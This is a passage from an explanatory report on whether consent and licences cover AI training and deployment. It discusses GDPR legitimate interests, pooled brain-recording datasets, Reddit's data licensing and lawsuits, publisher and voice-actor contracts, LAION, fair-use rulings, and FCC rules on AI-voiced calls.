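An open licence gives broad permission, but only under copyright. The current Creative Commons licences state that they do not license privacy or publicity rights, and the organisation responded to the IBM story by saying that copyright is a poor tool for protecting privacy. An open licence comes closest to consent from the person pictured when the photo is a self-portrait, because the subject also gave the permission. She could hardly complain that a stranger had copied it, but she could still object to a face scan.

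Developers can reply that asking everyone would leave them with small, skewed datasets, and that people missing from the data are harmed when the software misreads them. Sony's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark, released in 2025, has about 10,000 images of nearly 2,000 people from 81 countries and territories, all of whom agreed and were paid. That is enough to test a system for bias, as Sony intended, but it is about one per cent of the size of IBM's set. Consent is therefore plainly practical for measuring unfairness in face recognition, but much less so for training a large system from scratch.

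### Training without consent in Europe

European law gives AI developers an alternative to consent. The GDPR lets an organisation process personal data for its "legitimate interests" if it identifies a lawful and real interest, shows that it needs the data to pursue it, and establishes that the interests or rights of the people concerned do not outweigh it.

A company that relies on legitimate interests does not claim to have people's consent, but their expectations still count when its interests are weighed against theirs. In a December 2024 opinion requested by the Irish regulator, the European Data Protection Board accepted that legitimate interests can support AI training, but refused to treat the fact that data was public as decisive. It said regulators should consider where the data came from, the person's relationship with the developer, what the person could have foreseen, and whether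 they knew the data was online at all. A developer can improve its position by leaving out certain sources or by offering a right to object that goes further than the law requires.

The same opinion covers models that somebody trained unlawfully, and distinguishes three situations:

- If personal data remains in the model and the developer uses the model itself, regulators judge case by case whether the original breach makes the later use unlawful.
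- If another company deploys that model, it should first make an appropriate assessment of whether the developer broke the law.
- If the developer makes the model truly anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to the model's operation, and the breach does not taint it.

A developer cannot easily use the rule on anonymous models to launder data, because the chance of extracting anyone's personal data from the model, whether deliberately or by accident through ordinary questions, must be insignificant. The developer also remains liable for the unlawful training, and the Board said that regulators could order it to erase the dataset or even the model. The duty on a company that deploys someone else's model is the more practical change. It extends to deployers a check like the one the FTC expects of brokers and the CNIL expects of lead buyers.

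In 2024 Meta told European users of Facebook and Instagram that it would train AI on adults' public posts on the basis of legitimate interest. It paused the plan after the Irish regulator intervened, then went ahead in May 2025 after sending users notices with a link to an objection form. A German consumer organisation asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne to stop the training, but the court refused. The proceedings were urgent, so the judges made only a quick assessment. They accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest and no equally effective alternative, and gave weight to users' ability to object or make their posts private.

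That reasoning is persuasive for someone who reads her notifications. It is weaker for Maria if she appears in her sister's public posts but has no account through which Meta could notify her. It is also hard to say what she expected in 2011 about a technology that arrived a decade later.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding Article 88c to the GDPR, which would confirm that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI. The proposal is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* notes that it would also amend the GDPR's rule on reusing data for a new purpose.

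EU governments first opposed Article 88c but later accepted it. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reports that a compromise text of 15 April 2026 explicitly opposed the article. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced an agreed position on 21 October that includes the article, renumbered 88bis.

KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) summarises the Council's text, under which a company could process personal data to develop and run AI on the basis of a legitimate interest, without asking for consent. The company would still have to weigh that interest against those of the people concerned. Training data could contain sensitive data, such as health information, only incidentally. A company that found some would have to delete it or, where that is technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third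 parties. Under another new article, data with the names replaced by codes would no longer count as personal for a recipient who cannot identify anyone, so a buyer of such training data could fall outside the GDPR altogether.

*Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, counts the article as a gain. It argues that legal uncertainty has held back European AI and that the law should confirm that consent is not the only legal basis for large-scale training. This is a fair point, since many developers already rely on legitimate interests without being sure that a court would accept this basis.

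Critics think the text would settle the weighing of interests in advance. noyb's *AI*, a statement from the Austrian privacy group led by the lawyer Max Schrems, calls the text "digital expropriation" and warns that it would cover people who were never customers of an AI company, including things they typed decades ago. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, accepts that legitimate interest can be a proper basis when a company applies the three steps correctly, but fears that courts will read the article as a presumption that extensive reuse is lawful.

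Going by the wording KIberblick reports, noyb goes too far when it says that processing would automatically be lawful, because a company could still lose the weighing of interests. But noyb is right that the safeguards are thin. In March, EAIF (2026) described the Commission's draft as including a right to object that a company could not override. The Council's text refers instead to the existing right in Article 21, under which a company may refuse an objection if it has compelling grounds. The governments have therefore accepted the Commission's legal basis for training but dropped the strongest protection that came with it.

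None of this is law in December 2026. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, negotiations between the institutions can start only when the European Parliament has agreed its own position, which Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects in February 2027. Rudl also reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, whereas noyb says Germany supported it. Kitson (2026), in *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy*, reports a survey of 114 senior compliance professionals in Ireland's financial sector, who would have to apply the rule. Of these, 64% opposed letting organisations use personal data for AI without first obtaining consent, though the sample is small and from one industry. Article 88bis is still a draft, even where a contract cites it, so for now developers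 have to rely on the present GDPR and the Board's opinion.

### Brain recordings and the pooling problem

Hospitals and universities normally ask for written permission to collect medical and research data and limit who may use it, which should make this data better protected. Hanley, Yeh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* how those limits can fail without anyone deliberately breaking a rule.

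A brain foundation model is a general-purpose AI model trained on recordings of brain activity, such as electroencephalography (EEG), which picks up electrical signals through the scalp. Older systems learned a single task from examples that experts had labelled, such as "seizure" and "non-seizure", but a foundation model can learn from unlabelled recordings. Its developers hide a short stretch of a recording and train the model to predict the missing part from the signal on either side, repeating this tens of thousands of times until it has learned what brain signals usually look like. They can then adapt it to new tasks with very few examples. One such model, BrainWave, needed only five examples to detect early-stage Alzheimer's disease.

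Developers using this method draw on recordings from public clinical and research datasets, some decades old, and from commercial devices such as headbands. They often combine these sources into one training set. LaBraM, a model published in 2024, was trained on about 2,500 hours of EEG from around 20 datasets.

Suppose a hospital recorded Maria's brain activity in 2009 after she fainted. She signed a broad consent form, which describes future research in general terms because the studies haven't been planned yet. Hers allowed "research into neurological conditions". The hospital removed her name and shared the recording with a university under a data-use agreement, a contract in which the recipient promises, for example, to use the data only for research and not to try to identify anyone. The university pooled it with nineteen other datasets, trained a model and published it for anyone to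 download. A headband company then adapted the model to measure how well office workers concentrate.

Every step before the last has a plausible justification. The form allowed the university's research, and the university did not publish the recordings, which the agreement restricted. But the agreement binds only those who signed it, and the headband company did not. Each of the twenty datasets may have had its own limits, and a developer who trains a model on all of them can respect those limits only by applying the strictest to the whole model. Researchers have a reason not to do this, because a single non-commercial clause would then govern everything. Removing names makes the limits even easier to disregard, since American rules on human research generally do not require fresh consent for reusing data that no longer identifies anyone.

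Pooling patients' recordings has substantial benefits. Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disorder, affects about one person in a million each year, so no hospital could collect enough recordings to train a separate system to detect it. A patient who signed a broad form in the hope of helping others might be delighted that her recordings helped train a model to detect the disease. She would probably feel differently about the concentration headband, but the same trained model supports both uses. Hanley and colleagues suggest managing such data through stewardship and collective governance rather than ownership and copyright, with some body answerable to the patients deciding on new uses. For pooled data this seems more promising than a better form, because nobody writing a form in 2009 could have mentioned the headband.

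### Can anyone consent to general-purpose training?

Pistilli and Trevelin argue that people can agree to the first use of their data in training but cannot meaningfully agree to the countless outputs it may later make possible. They give the example of a voice actor who records for a text-to-speech system and allows its use in audiobooks. The trained model could imitate the actor endorsing a politician or giving financial advice. The GDPR requires consent to be specific and informed, and on their view nobody can be informed about an open-ended set of results. Consent must also be revocable, but the influence of one person's data is very hard to remove from a trained model.

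Part of this argument would also invalidate consent that we accept as valid. People validly agree to things whose consequences they cannot foresee whenever they publish a memoir or join a long medical study. The GDPR's recitals allow consent to "certain areas of scientific research" where researchers cannot fully state the purpose at the start. The actor needs to know which kinds of use the company will permit, and the company can specify these without listing every sentence the model might speak. The argument is much stronger for a general-purpose model, because the developer declines to limit the kinds of use. If Maria reads "We will use your posts to train AI", she learns what will happen to her posts but almost nothing about how the model will be used.

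One reply is to ask by category. A platform could request separate permission for improving its search, generating images and recognising faces, and people could accept one and refuse another. This suits clearly defined purposes, but it works only if later users stay within the permitted categories. Someone who never saw people's choices could download a model and adapt it for face recognition.

Another response is collective bargaining. The American actors' union SAG-AFTRA has agreements with the voice companies Replica Studios and Narrativ that let members opt in or out and give them some say over how companies use their voices. Pistilli and Trevelin doubt how far this will protect them. But the Narrativ agreement, reached in 2024, also requires advertisers to get the performer's consent for each advertisement that uses the copied voice. This answers much of the scope objection, because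 performers are asked to agree to a specific use. It depends, however, on a union, an identifiable voice and a company that wants to stay on good terms with the union and the performer, none of which the people in IBM's Flickr pictures had.

The remaining response is to stop claiming consent and rely on legitimate interests instead. The developer then has to justify itself to a regulator rather than point to a click, which is more honest when the click meant little. However, Maria loses her veto and gets a right to object, which is useful only if she learns about the training in time. For general-purpose models trained on ordinary people's posts and photographs, relying on legitimate interests is usually more defensible. The case for asking permission is much stronger for voices, faces and medical recordings, where the uses can be named and the harm is personal.

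### Testing whether the original purpose covers training

A reviewer should first read the consent form, privacy policy or upload page from the time of collection, and read the dataset's licence last. The earlier documents are better evidence of what people thought they were doing, because the licence records what the previous holder allows.

The reviewer should next describe the training as concretely as the original purpose, because "improving AI" is too vague to compare with that purpose. The description should state what the model will do, who else will be able to use it, and whether they can adapt it to other tasks. If the developer plans to publish the model, the reviewer should assume that somebody will adapt it.

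The GDPR lists factors for comparing the original purpose with the new one, and they are useful outside Europe too. They include the link between the purposes, the context of collection and the person's relationship with the collector, the nature of the data, the possible consequences for people, and safeguards such as encryption. If the collector relied on consent, European regulators generally expect it to ask again for a new purpose, even if these factors favor the new use.

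| Dataset | What people gave it for | Does that purpose cover the training? |
|---|---|---|
| OkCupid photos | Meeting partners on the site | No, and the privacy policy did not allow the transfer |
| Diversity in Faces | Photographers shared pictures for reuse, while the people pictured often agreed to nothing beyond the photograph | Possibly for copyright, but not for measuring faces |
| Public Facebook and Instagram posts | Speaking to friends and the public | Not by itself, so Meta relies on legitimate interests |
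| Maria's EEG recording | Her own care, then research into neurological conditions | Probably for a model of brain disease, but not for the headband |

A reviewer should list each source in a pooled dataset separately. If nobody can find the original terms for a source, the reviewer should treat its purpose as unknown and leave it out, because permission given for other sources does not cover it. If the purpose people agreed to does not cover the training, the developer can ask them again, drop the source, or argue for a basis other than consent and accept the duties that come with it. The developer should decide before training starts, because it cannot simply remove a source from a trained model.

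## Whether platforms and publishers can license what their contributors made

An AI developer that does not want to argue over consent or legitimate interests can buy a licence from a platform or publisher, under a contract that sets a price and gives the developer someone to sue. But this is a copyright licence, and sellers can license only the rights they hold. Its value therefore depends on what rights the original contributor, such as a writer, photographer or actor, gave the seller.

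### What Reddit's users grant

Suppose Maria described her fainting spells on Reddit in 2015. She owned the copyright in that post as soon as she wrote it, and still does. Under Reddit's user agreement, you "retain any ownership rights you have in Your Content". SerpApi (2026), a Texas company that sells copies of Google's search results, quotes this clause against Reddit in court.

The same agreement gives Reddit a licence to its users' posts. For users outside the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland, the licence is "worldwide, royalty-free, perpetual, irrevocable, non-exclusive, transferable, and sublicensable", according to the wording The Stack printed in 2024 as news of Reddit's first AI deal was emerging. The licence lets Reddit copy, modify, adapt and distribute a post and "prepare derivative works" from it, and it covers any name, username, voice or likeness that came with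 the post.

Most of those words work against Maria. "Royalty-free" means Reddit owes her nothing, whatever it earns. "Perpetual" and "irrevocable" mean she cannot end the licence by closing her account. "Sublicensable" lets Reddit pass the permission to other companies, and without it a deal with an AI developer would be worthless. Only "non-exclusive" helps her, because it lets her license the same post to anyone else.

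None of the verbs mentions AI, but training begins with copying and adapting text, so an American judge who gives the words their ordinary meaning would probably hold that they cover it. Maria's best reply is that "copy, modify, distribute" on a discussion site suggests showing posts on phones and in search results. She can also ask which terms she accepted. Continued use of a site usually counts as accepting its new terms, but someone who left in 2016 accepted only the older ones.

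Reddit sells licences to what its users post. PPC Land's *Google's SerpApi case forces its licensing deals into the open* reports that Google signed a deal in February 2024, worth a reported $60 million a year, for material to train its Gemini models, and that the two companies entered renewal talks in July 2026. OpenAI also has an agreement with Reddit. Investors expected more deals, and The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026) reports that Reddit's shares fell 21% after it announced no new licences with its second-quarter results, even though quarterly sales had risen 61% to $805 million.

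Maria receives none of the money. If Reddit divided the whole Google fee equally among its 130 million daily users, each would get about 46 cents a year.

Reddit's defence of the arrangement is better than the fine print suggests, because buyers have to accept conditions that scrapers don't. In its Public Content Policy, which is part of the user agreement, Reddit promises to license posts only where it can know who is using them and why, restrict harmful uses, and make buyers honour deletions. No individual user could get Google to agree to any of that. But Reddit can change the policy, and Maria is not a party to its contract with Google. If Google ignored a deletion, she would depend on Reddit to complain to one of its biggest customers.

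### Reddit against Anthropic

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has no licence from Reddit. Reddit sued it in a San Francisco court in June 2025, alleging that it had scraped posts to train Claude. The alleged bot visits number 100,000 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*). Reddit claimed breach of the user agreement, trespass on its servers, interference with its contracts, unjust enrichment and unfair competition. It did not claim copyright infringement, and could hardly have done so, because a non-exclusive licensee cannot sue for that.

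Anthropic moved Reddit's case to federal court, arguing that the claims were in substance copyright claims. Federal copyright law overrides a state-law claim if the work is of a kind that copyright covers and the right claimed is equivalent to one that copyright gives. On 30 March 2026 Judge Trina Thompson found that only the first condition was met. Posts are original expression, but the user agreement imposed duties of a different kind from copyright's, as Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2026) explains. The judge listed restrictions on how and why visitors may use the site, strain on its servers, and "privacy covenants owed to users", in a passage that Bloomberg Law's *Reddit Gets Anthropic AI Scraping Suit Sent Back to State Court* (2026) quotes. She sent the case back to state court in San Francisco without deciding whether Anthropic broke the agreement.

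In Reddit's contract claim, the judge treated Anthropic as bound by terms it accepted by using the site. Maria accepted hers in much the same way. Anyone who sympathises with her but wants to hold Anthropic to the user agreement will struggle to explain why it does not also bind the people who posted, though Anthropic has lawyers to read such terms and Maria does not.

### Posts taken from Google's results

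A site's contract binds only the companies that agree to it. In October 2025 Reddit sued four companies that it accused of taking its content without one. Three of them, SerpApi, Oxylabs and AWMProxy, collect search results in bulk. The fourth, Perplexity, runs an AI "answer engine" and allegedly used SerpApi's tool to fetch Reddit posts from Google's results pages. Reddit's *Complaint* (2025) puts the number of pages the scrapers collected in two weeks at nearly three billion. Google's records, which Reddit obtained by subpoena, show more than 1.8 billion for SerpApi alone in the first thirteen days of July 2025.

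Reddit relied on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 law that forbids bypassing a technical measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. The measure here was SearchGuard, Google's system of hidden tests and puzzles that admits people and blocks bots. SerpApi and Perplexity asked the court to dismiss the case, and on 31 July 2026 Judge Paul Engelmayer, in New York, mostly refused. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* summarises his reasons.

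| Claim | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing an access control (SerpApi and Perplexity) | Survived | SearchGuard can control access even though people may read the same pages |
| Selling a tool for bypassing one (SerpApi) | Survived | SerpApi did not dispute that it designed or marketed the tool for this |
| Selling a tool that defeats copy protection (SerpApi) | Dismissed | SearchGuard controls who gets in, not what they do with the content afterwards |
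| Unfair competition and unjust enrichment | Dismissed | Both were really complaints about copying, which copyright law alone governs |
| Civil conspiracy | Survived | Agreeing to get round a barrier is something more than copying |

The decision in the fourth row is hard to reconcile with the California ruling, in which the judge held that copyright law did not override the same two kinds of claim. Lawyers for each side can therefore cite a decision that supports them.

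SerpApi mainly argued that Reddit had no right to sue. Users wrote over 99.99% of what is on the site, and Reddit holds only a non-exclusive licence to it. SerpApi accused Reddit in its brief of wanting to be "the gatekeeper, and the toll collector" for other people's writing. In Techdirt's *Reddit's 'AI Scraping' Lawsuit Is An Attack On The Open Internet* (2025), Mike Masnick objects more broadly to companies walling off the open web and charging for entry.

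Judge Engelmayer based his answer on the text of the statute. Only an owner or exclusive licensee can sue for copyright infringement, but the DMCA gives a claim to "any person injured" by someone bypassing an access control. He found that Reddit had plausibly alleged three injuries: its own staff had written tens of thousands of the posts, it had lost a possible licence fee because Perplexity had no reason to pay for what SerpApi could fetch, and the scraping undermined its promise that deleted posts stay deleted. The judge thought that promise important because it lets people write frankly about addiction, fertility or trauma, much as Maria wrote about fainting.

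The statute supports that reading, but the result is odd. SerpApi is right that Reddit wants to protect its sales, and the injury to those sales helps Reddit get into court. Its users' privacy also helps, but any damages go to Reddit.

### Why Google lost the same argument

Eleven days earlier a judge in California, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, had dismissed Google's own suit against SerpApi over the same SearchGuard system. She did not limit the DMCA to copyright owners either. But the statute covers a barrier only if it operates "with the authority of the copyright owner", and Google had not alleged that the photographers, music publishers and others whose work appears in its results had ever asked it to protect that work. Permission to display a picture does not imply permission to restrict access to it. She permanently dismissed the claims over results that contained no copyrighted work and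 gave Google 21 days to amend the rest.

Reddit had filled that gap. It alleged that its contract obliges Google to protect the posts from unauthorised third parties, and that its users had authorised Reddit to protect them. Judge Engelmayer accepted that owners need only authorise protection in general, not each new security system. internetcases' *Reddit DMCA anticircumvention decision strengthens the value of structured data licensing* recommends writing such clauses into every licence.

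Google responded with an amended complaint on 10 August, which cites the Reddit contract, agreements with two unnamed partners, and Google's own privacy policy. SerpApi has asked the judge to dismiss that version too. PPC Land's *SerpApi asks judge to end Google's scraping case over three unseen contracts* reports SerpApi's objection that Google describes the agreements without filing them.

So Reddit's case against laundering itself relies on a permission passed along twice, from users to Reddit and from Reddit to Google. Nobody asked Maria whether she wanted bots kept away from her post. SerpApi argued that the clause, a promise in Reddit's privacy policy to protect users' information, concerns encryption and staff access, not copyright. A judge takes the plaintiff's allegations as true at this stage, so the point may come up again. Inferring from Maria's click that she permitted the barrier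 is still a small step, much smaller than inferring that she permitted the sale to Google, because most people who delete an embarrassing post would be glad of the barrier.

Some users object to that sale more than to the scraping. The clearest protest was at Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. After the site announced a deal with OpenAI in May 2024, some contributors tried to delete or deface their own answers, and the site restored the text and suspended accounts. Like Reddit, these contributors object that somebody is profiting from a body of writing without the necessary permission, but they think it is their permission that is needed, while Reddit thinks it is Reddit's.

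Reddit's managers have also begun to dislike how its content is used after it is licensed. PYMNTS's *Reddit CEO Pushes Back Against AI-Powered Search Results* (2026) reports Steve Huffman's concerns about Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written answers in its search results. Reddit can raise these concerns in its renewal talks.

### Authors whose publishers sold training rights

Authors sign longer contracts than forum users do, and the outcome depends on which kind they signed.

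Academic authors often transfer their copyright to the publisher, or give it an exclusive licence for the full term of copyright. In May 2024 Informa, which owns the publisher Taylor & Francis, announced that Microsoft would pay an initial $10 million for access to its content. Many of the affected scholars learned of the deal from the news and had no way to opt out. Those who had assigned their copyright had very little legal ground for complaint, because the publisher was licensing its own property, though they could ask for any royalties their contracts gave them. There is still a moral objection to the transfer form itself, since hardly anyone who signed one in 2005 had language models in mind.

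Trade authors usually keep the copyright and license particular rights, such as print, audio and translation. The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, maintains that publishers with ordinary trade contracts must ask authors before licensing their books for AI training. Two American rulings from 2001 support its argument. In *New York Times v. Tasini*, the Supreme Court held that newspapers could not put freelancers' articles into electronic databases without their permission. In *Random House v. Rosetta Books*, a New York judge refused to interpret the right to publish novels "in book form" as including e-books.

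But publishers with broad contracts will rely on a case that went the other way. In 1998 a federal appeals court held that Disney could release *Fantasia* on home video under a 1939 licence to record Stravinsky's music "in any manner, medium or form" for a motion picture, although home video did not exist in 1939. Courts in such cases ask what the words would fairly have covered. "In book form" is narrow, and training a model does not produce a book, but a grant of "all electronic uses" would be much harder for the author to contest.

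HarperCollins avoided the question of whether it could license its authors' books by asking them for permission. In November 2024 it offered authors $2,500 per title, half of a $5,000 fee, for a three-year AI training licence on some older non-fiction books. Authors could refuse, and some did so publicly. The offer is good evidence that opt-in licensing works where the contributors are known, the works are long and each one is worth something to the buyer.

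It is poor evidence about Reddit. Finding and paying the author of every comment would cost more than the 46 cents, so requiring each contributor to opt in and be paid would, for short posts, probably mean no payment and a smaller dataset. Supporters of such a rule can fairly answer that a right to refuse has value even when the fee is trivial. Maria may not want half a dollar for her medical history but may well want to keep it out of Gemini. A setting that let users withhold their posts from AI sales would respect that wish at little cost, and Reddit would not have to pay anyone.

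Reddit has good reason to use broad terms, since it could not run its site if it had to renegotiate with millions of people whenever a new kind of screen or search engine appeared. Users also get a free service, and those who dislike the terms can post elsewhere. These reasons justify the permissions the service needs to work. Selling the archive for another company's AI project is a separate business that brings in roughly 2% of Reddit's revenue on the Google figures, so it is hard to argue that the site depends on it.

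### Two voices bought for something else

In 2019 and 2020 the voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage took jobs through the freelance marketplace Fiverr. Their clients turned out to be employees of Lovo, a Californian company that sells AI-generated voice-overs. Lehrman says his recordings were for academic research, and Sage says hers were for internal radio tests, according to The Decoder's *Voice actors sue AI company over alleged unauthorized voice clones*. They later heard their voices in YouTube videos and podcasts they had not been hired for, and sued for more than $5 million.

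Unlike Maria, who can point only to Reddit's standard terms, the actors say the buyer told them of a specific and limited purpose before they agreed. If they are right about the facts, this is consent laundering in its plainest form, and it involved no intermediary because Lovo was both the collector and the downstream user.

In July 2025 Judge Paul Oetken let the contract claims go ahead, along with claims under the right of publicity, which protects a person's name, image or voice from commercial use without permission. He dismissed the trademark claims and most of the copyright claims, as Loeb & Loeb's *Lehrman v. Lovo Inc* (2025) reports. Copyright in a recording covers the recording but not the sound of the voice, so a clone that speaks new sentences copies nothing that copyright protects. Crowell & Moring's *Fundamental Copyright Principles Underscored in AI Context* (2025) adds that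 the judge allowed the actors to rewrite their claim that training on the recordings was an infringement, and they did.

No court will decide that claim soon. Lovo filed for liquidation under Chapter 7 of the US Bankruptcy Code, and the judge halted the case on 28 May 2026, less than three weeks before a hearing on the rewritten claim. Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors' Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm's Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that Lovo estimated its assets at $245,224, under 5% of what the actors sought. The actors may recover very little, although they had better evidence of a narrow purpose than almost anyone else in these disputes.

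A buyer of voice recordings should ask for the messages sent to the speakers as well as the contract, because a signed release that permits "any use" is much weaker if the job advert promised a research project.

### Data gathered for research, models built for sale

In 2022 LAION, a German non-profit, published LAION-5B, a collection of 5.85 billion captioned images, without asking or paying for permission. A group that included university researchers trained Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion, on parts of the collection. Stability had helped to fund LAION. Andy Baio had this arrangement in mind when he wrote about data laundering.

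To build the collection, LAION took copies of web pages from Common Crawl, an American non-profit that archives the public web, and picked out the addresses of images along with the text attached to them. It downloaded each image, used software to score how well the text described it, and discarded pairs with low scores. It then published the addresses and captions, but not the images.

A 2019 directive introduced two exceptions to European copyright law for "text and data mining", the automated analysis of large amounts of material.

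| | Research exception (Article 3) | General exception (Article 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Who may rely on it | Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions | Anyone, including companies |
| Purpose | Scientific research | Any |
| Can the copyright owner opt out? | No | Yes, by reserving the right in an appropriate way |

The photographer Robert Kneschke found one of his pictures in the dataset and sued LAION for downloading it. The Hamburg Regional Court ruled against him in September 2024. It held that building the dataset counted as scientific research because LAION made it available to researchers for free, even though companies could use it too. A research organisation loses the exception for scientific research if a company has decisive influence over it and gets preferential access to the results, but Kneschke had not proved that this was true of LAION. A higher court in Hamburg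 upheld the result in December 2025 and allowed a further appeal.

The ruling helps AI companies less than it may seem, because the research exception does not pass to those who use LAION's dataset. LAION supplies a list of links, so a company that wants to train on the pictures has to download each one itself. Each download is a new copy that needs its own legal justification. The company would normally rely on Article 4, so a photographer who has validly opted out can object to the company's copying even though he could not object to LAION's.

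There is a gap when a university downloads the images, trains a model under the research exception and gives the finished model to a company, which might never copy a picture itself. The directive restricts what may be done with the stored copies but has nothing specific on a model made from them. Whether a model contains copies of its training data therefore matters, and European courts have not answered that question consistently. A Munich court held in November 2025 that OpenAI's models had reproduced song lyrics they had memorised, while the High Court in London decided the same month that Stable Diffusion does not store copies of the pictures it was trained on.

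### The argument that training needs no licence

American developers often say they need nobody's permission. US copyright law allows "fair use", which a judge assesses by weighing the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on its market. They argue that a model that learns patterns from millions of books does something quite different from a book, and that human writers learn by reading too.

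Three trial judges reached different conclusions in 2025 about whether training AI on copyrighted work is fair use. Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training on books was highly transformative and fair use, but he did not excuse the company for keeping a library of pirated copies. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta, mainly because the plaintiffs had offered little evidence of harm. He suggested that other authors could win by showing that large numbers of machine-written books would damage the market for theirs. A judge in Delaware rejected fair use for Ross Intelligence, a start-up that had copied the legal publisher Westlaw's material to build a competing research tool.

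Judges Alsup and Chhabria declined to count the authors' lost training fees as harm, because doing so would assume the authors were owed those fees. By their reasoning, the price Google pays Reddit does not prove that anyone else has to pay it.

Developers who rely only on fair use are not laundering consent, because they do not claim to have it. The problem arises when a company uses both arguments, citing a licence as proof that contributors agreed when it would have trained on their work anyway. Fair use is also a defence only to copyright claims. It does not excuse a breach of contract, and it is at best a doubtful defence to a claim of circumventing a technical barrier. Law360's *The Future Of Gen AI Training Amid Reddit Data Scraping Suit* (2025) makes this point about Reddit's case, which concerns access to the posts rather than their use. Fair use also does not supply the separate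 lawful basis that Europe requires for using personal data.

### Tracing a licence back to the person who could grant it

Suppose a developer licenses a dataset of posts from a forum, and it includes one Maria made in 2015. The post contains three paragraphs of her own, a passage she copied from a medical textbook, and a photograph of her that her sister took.

The developer should first check whether its contract with the forum says the forum owns its users' posts or only has a right to sublicense them. A seller that claims ownership has either misunderstood its terms or is misrepresenting them. A forum can usually claim only a right to sublicense, so the developer needs the terms that Maria accepted, in the version that applied in her country on the date of her post. A later version helps only if she kept using the site after it took effect. The terms must allow sublicensing and be worded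 broadly enough to cover copying for training.

Maria's license for her own three paragraphs passes through the forum to the developer, at least under American copyright law. She had no right to license the textbook passage, so the forum got no rights to it from her and could pass none on, whatever its contract with the developer promises. The same is true of the photograph, because her sister owns the copyright and the clause about likeness could cover only Maria's face.

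Anyone buying from a publisher should ask for sample contracts from each decade and each type of book, and check whether the author assigned the copyright or granted only particular rights. Co-authors, translators and illustrators may have separate contracts, and a textbook can contain hundreds of pictures that the publisher licensed only for print. For voice recordings, the buyer should ask for the original advert and messages, and check whether the actor knew the recordings would be used to train a machine to speak like them.

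If the data came from a research collection, there may be no licence to trace. The developer should then record who downloaded the files, when, and under which exception, and should not rely on the research body's exception for its own copies. A Law360 article suggests keeping a "provenance ledger" for training sets, a running record of where each source came from and what authorised its use. The ledger should also have a column for the person who made the work. That column will be empty for much of a large web dataset. The developer cannot honestly describe those items as licensed, so it will have to decide whether it can defend fair use or a mining exception for them.

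## Borrowed consent when AI systems are used on people

Buying a licence settles, at best, what data a developer may train a model on. Other companies then use the finished system on people who may never have posted a photograph. Sales firms use it to phone them, colleagues to transcribe their meetings, and clinics to write up their appointments. The companies using it, often called deployers, usually claim that the person agreed, but often mean that somebody else was responsible for asking.

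### AI voices on the phone

Suppose the debt firm that called Maria replaces its sales staff with a conversational AI voice. Its live calls from a bought list mostly fell outside the TCPA's consent requirement for robocalls, but its AI-voiced calls are covered. The FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) confirmed that AI-generated voices, whether invented or cloned from a real person, are "artificial" under the TCPA because "a person is not speaking them". An AI-voiced call therefore needs the same consent as a recorded one.

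The ruling also rejects the argument that software as good as a live agent should count as one. The FCC had already decided in 2020 that a call is a robocall even when a person uses a "soundboard" to choose which recorded clip to play next. Yodel, one of the companies that had asked about soundboards, is the telemarketer that later accepted a ban over calls to leads from a consent farm.

Courts no longer have to follow the FCC's readings of the TCPA, but its reading that AI-generated voices are "artificial" is more likely than most to survive in court, because the word is in the statute and its ordinary meaning fits.

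The debt firm needs consent to use its AI voice, and the only consent it has came with the lead it bought. That may be enough on paper. MediaAlpha's form, for instance, already authorised artificial voices. But a shopper who read those words probably pictured a recorded message, not a machine that asks about her debts and answers her objections.

In 2024 the FCC proposed rules to close that gap. Akin Gump's *FCC Continues Focus on AI, Targeting Robocalls and Political Advertisements* lists a duty to disclose an AI voice at the start of the call, and the Commission also asked whether AI calls should need separate consent. The American Association of Political Consultants objected that the definition of AI calls was too broad because it included texts and predictive algorithms, and that the extra disclaimers would heavily burden campaigns (AAPC, 2024). EPIC, a privacy group, asked for explicit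 consent only where the AI converses or copies a particular person's voice, and accepted that many AI calls merely remind someone of an appointment. EPIC's distinction is better because it follows what a person could have expected. However, it would do little about lead sellers, who could add "including AI-generated calls" to the small print above the same partner list.

### The petition to call voters without asking

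Political callers may play recorded messages to landlines without consent, but they need consent to play them to mobiles, according to the FCC's *Political Campaign Robocalls and Robotexts Rules Consumer Guide*. On 31 August 2026 Club for Growth, a right-leaning economic policy group, asked the FCC to lift the mobile requirement for anyone making noncommercial political calls, including calls with AI voices.

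The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026) sets out the conditions the group offered, which were borrowed from the landline rules. A caller could ring a number at most three times in 30 days, would have to provide an automated opt-out and keep a do-not-call list, and could not make calls that cost the recipient money.

Club for Growth says AI calls would help political groups reach voters in more languages and improve polling, but its main argument is about free speech. The FCC already exempts some mobile calls about parcels and bank accounts, and the group's president, David McIntosh, told the Associated Press that calls to voters deserve at least as much constitutional protection as calls about parcels (ABC News, *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms*, 2026).

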